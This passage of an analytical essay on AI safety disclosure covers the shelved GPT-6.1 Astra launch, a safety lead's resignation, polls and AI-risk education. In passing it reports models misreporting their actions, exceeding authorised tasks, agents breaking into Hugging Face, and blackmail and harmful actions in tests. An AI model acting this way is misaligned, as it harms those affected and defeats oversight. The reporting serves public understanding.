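The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, is closer to what system cards usually cover. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* credits The Wall Street Journal with breaking the story and reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not name. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised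 task without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

The GPT-5.6 card had already described both faults in Sol, but in September readers couldn't learn how large the problem was in GPT-6.1. Its predecessor was presumably GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its "most aligned model", so GPT-6.1 could be worse than Astra and still better behaved than Sol, or it could be far worse than both.

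OpenAI deserves credit for holding the model back, which The Free Press Journal calls a rare step for a major developer. But SB 53 ties public reports to releases, so OpenAI could judge a model too unsafe to release and not have to publish any test results. Without those results, outsiders can't tell how strict the company's standard is, which they would need to know to judge the next model that passes.

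### What David Robinson objected to

Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Few people knew the cards better, but most of his essay is about other subjects, so his resignation may not be a judgment on them.

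Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards. He argues that this approach guarantees periodic failures that get bigger as the models get more capable. He blames constant sprints from one launch to the next and, in a passage quoted by Mint, a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants the companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

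Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long and rather sensational Chinese account, includes two of his more specific complaints. He said that, to his knowledge, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also described a later incident in which OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a model in training, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

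In its August report on Hugging Face, OpenAI had written that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule applied here, the responders took five times that long.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports Robinson's view that current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after deployment. This is his one argument that bears directly on the contents of system cards, and it weakens every reassuring score in them. But he was criticising the state of the science, and OpenAI had already published much the same caveat in the revised GPT-6 Astra card.

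Mint's account of the essay contains no complaint that the reports were inaccurate or that anyone had made him soften them. According to Wallstreetcn, on 10 September he was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency, which is weak evidence that, less than a month before he left, he thought the reports were worth improving. His resignation is evidence that a company can publish long and fairly candid reports while the person in charge of them thinks the company is being reckless. It does not prove that OpenAI's cards are dishonest.

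OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also told journalists that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

The cancelled launch five days before the essay supports the claim about holding back models. So does the pause in training, which The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* lists alongside notices to more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. But Robinson could cite the same events as support for his view, because OpenAI paused training after the accident. The company's own August account, which reports signs it missed in late May, fits the pattern he describes fairly well.

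Other insiders were divided. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI for nearly nine years, agreed with Robinson's central criticism and thought that safety practices that had been adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. A well-known commentator who posts as "roon" called iterative deployment a great success. Wallstreetcn, which reports both reactions, also mentions that Robinson had hired a public relations firm to handle the attention. The essay was part of a planned public departure, though that doesn't make him wrong.

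### What the polls can show

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published five days after Robinson's essay, describes an AP-NORC poll of US adults. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

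Showing that the summer's events caused these numbers would require answers to the same questions from before July, but the most readily available older polls asked different ones. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) describes a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers the 2025 Axios Harris poll.

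| Poll | Choice put to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 18–21 July 2023, 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
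| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026, US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Differences in question wording explain the drop from 72% and 77% to 64% much better than Americans becoming more relaxed about the pace of AI after a summer of break-ins. The Harris poll seems to have offered no middle answer, while more than a quarter of people in the AP-NORC poll chose one. The share who wanted faster progress was 8% in both 2023 and 2026.

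The fear of extinction isn't new either. In the 2023 survey, three years before the Hugging Face attack, three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That is almost the same as Quinnipiac's 73%, but believing that something could happen is different from being concerned about it. Opinion may also have shifted from "somewhat" to "very" concerned, which Quinnipiac's combined figure would hide. Still, the two figures give no reason to think that the events of 2026 created the fear.

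Even two identical polls, one in June and one in October, couldn't isolate the cause, because the midterm campaign was under way and data centres had become an issue in major races. People can also mean different things by "too fast". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Los Angeles Times that his biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten people in the poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

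Pollsters could get closer to an answer by questioning the same people before and after an event. They could also compare people who had heard about the break-ins with people who hadn't, although those who follow AI news probably differ in other ways too.

None of these questions measures what people know. One person could be very concerned about AI and wrongly believe that ChatGPT had attacked Hugging Face on a customer's instructions. Another could know what happened and be fairly calm about it, because the agents had been running without the usual safeguards. The poll would count both, but only the second understands the risk. Theusch mentioned the film *Terminator* as something people relate to, then said there was nothing he could really do to control AI. A system card would not have helped him much with that, but knowing what his representatives could require of the companies might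 have.

### Teaching people about AI risk

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is probably the best single account of AI risk that doesn't come from a company. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. It explains evidence and disagreements at length, which system cards rarely do, but it is hundreds of pages long and meant mainly for policymakers. Most people will hear about it through the news, if at all.

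Public courses in AI have tended to teach how the technology works and how to use it. Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki helped to launch in 2018, has had more than a million students. The original version gave sensible introductions to machine learning and bias, and it also taught that the Terminator wasn't coming and that fears of superintelligence were far-fetched, a common view among computer scientists at the time. The course is a good example of why teaching about AI risk needs updating as much as system cards do.

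Official programmes have had a similar emphasis. President Trump's executive order of April 2025 on AI education created a national student competition and stressed skills for future jobs. A month later, the European Commission and the OECD published a broader draft framework for schools, which included judging whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI produces. That skill would help someone reading a chatbot's medical advice, but it has less to do with an AI agent breaking into a company the student has never heard of. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, covered the staff of companies that make or use AI, not the public.

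BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit based in London, runs online courses on AI safety, mostly for people who are thinking of working on it. Its students are already interested in the subject, so the courses can't work like public health advice, which has to reach people who aren't looking for it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on how information about AI risk affects people's beliefs. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present-day harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks.

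Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. The researchers had mainly wanted to know whether concern about immediate harms would fall. People were much more worried about the immediate harms throughout.

The study should reassure anyone who feared that talk of extinction would distract people from everything else. It also shows that headlines can change how worried people are, even though they have little room for evidence and so can't teach people much. The autumn's news may have had a similar effect, though people pay more attention to a headline in a survey than to one they scroll past. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern rather than knowledge, so their study can't show whether anyone understood AI risk better afterwards.

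A test of teaching would need to measure what people understand. Researchers could give one group a lesson on the Hugging Face attack and another group the news coverage, then ask both a few weeks later what the agents had been trying to do, whether the public could use the model involved and what might have stopped the attack. They could also measure worry, though a good lesson might make some people more worried and others less.

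### Should companies be the public's main source?

The first argument for relying on the companies is that they have information outsiders lack. Hugging Face could see the attack on its own servers but couldn't identify the model. Only Anthropic could search its 141,006 test runs, and after finding that it had missed some, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Reporters and teachers can't explain incidents that nobody has disclosed.

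The companies' documents can also be very good teaching material. Anthropic published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it. In one simulated version of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic points out that the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A class could usefully spend an hour on what the 30% does and doesn't mean. Headlines often give only the figure, as they did with Opus 4's blackmail test.

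System cards have an advantage over incident reports because companies publish them whether or not anything has gone wrong. Without the GPT-5.6 card, for example, OpenAI could more easily have presented July's file deletions as a complete surprise.

The case against relying on companies' accounts is that companies also interpret the facts they disclose, as Anthropic did in its July report. Nobody has shown that the company was trying to mislead. It wanted to disclose quickly and, working from a preliminary analysis, gave the most natural interpretation of what Claude had written. That interpretation was also more comfortable for Anthropic, since an operational failure is easier to fix than a model that ignores evidence. A teacher who prepared a lesson from the report in August would have taught students that Claude had honestly mistaken the internet for a simulation. Anthropic corrected its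 account in September, but the teacher would have had to be following closely to notice.

Self-interest can lead a company to alarm the public as well as reassure it. Constellation Research, which advises businesses on technology, asked in a headline whether the hacking disclosure was "real worry or marketing". The disclosures seem more likely to have hurt Anthropic than helped it, since the incidents became evidence in Coxon's warning and in the case for new laws. But even mistaken suspicion does harm, because people who think every warning from an AI company is an advertisement will discount the true ones too.

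Company documents also leave out most of what the public argued about in the autumn, including Coxon's view of the race and Robinson's view of the culture. It would be strange to expect a company to publish either. Robinson concluded, according to Wallstreetcn, that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside. A resignation letter is a poor way to educate people, since it comes from one person, often at a bitter moment, and outsiders can rarely check it. The News International similarly considers predictions of human extinction impossible to test. Still, people inside the companies know things that safety tests don't measure.

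The best arrangement so far has been to let outsiders examine the companies' evidence and publish their own conclusions. METR and Redwood Research released an independent report on the Hugging Face agents on the same day that OpenAI released its own. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information. This gives METR evidence it can use to dispute Anthropic's account of what happened, which a teacher or reporter with only a system card usually lacks.

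Both companies still had to agree to the access, and a company with more to hide might refuse. The investigators also write mainly for specialists. METR's job is to work out why Mythos 5 ignored the evidence it had, not to explain the answer to the general public. The public bodies that explain the safety of medicines or food to the public have so far had little to do with AI models.
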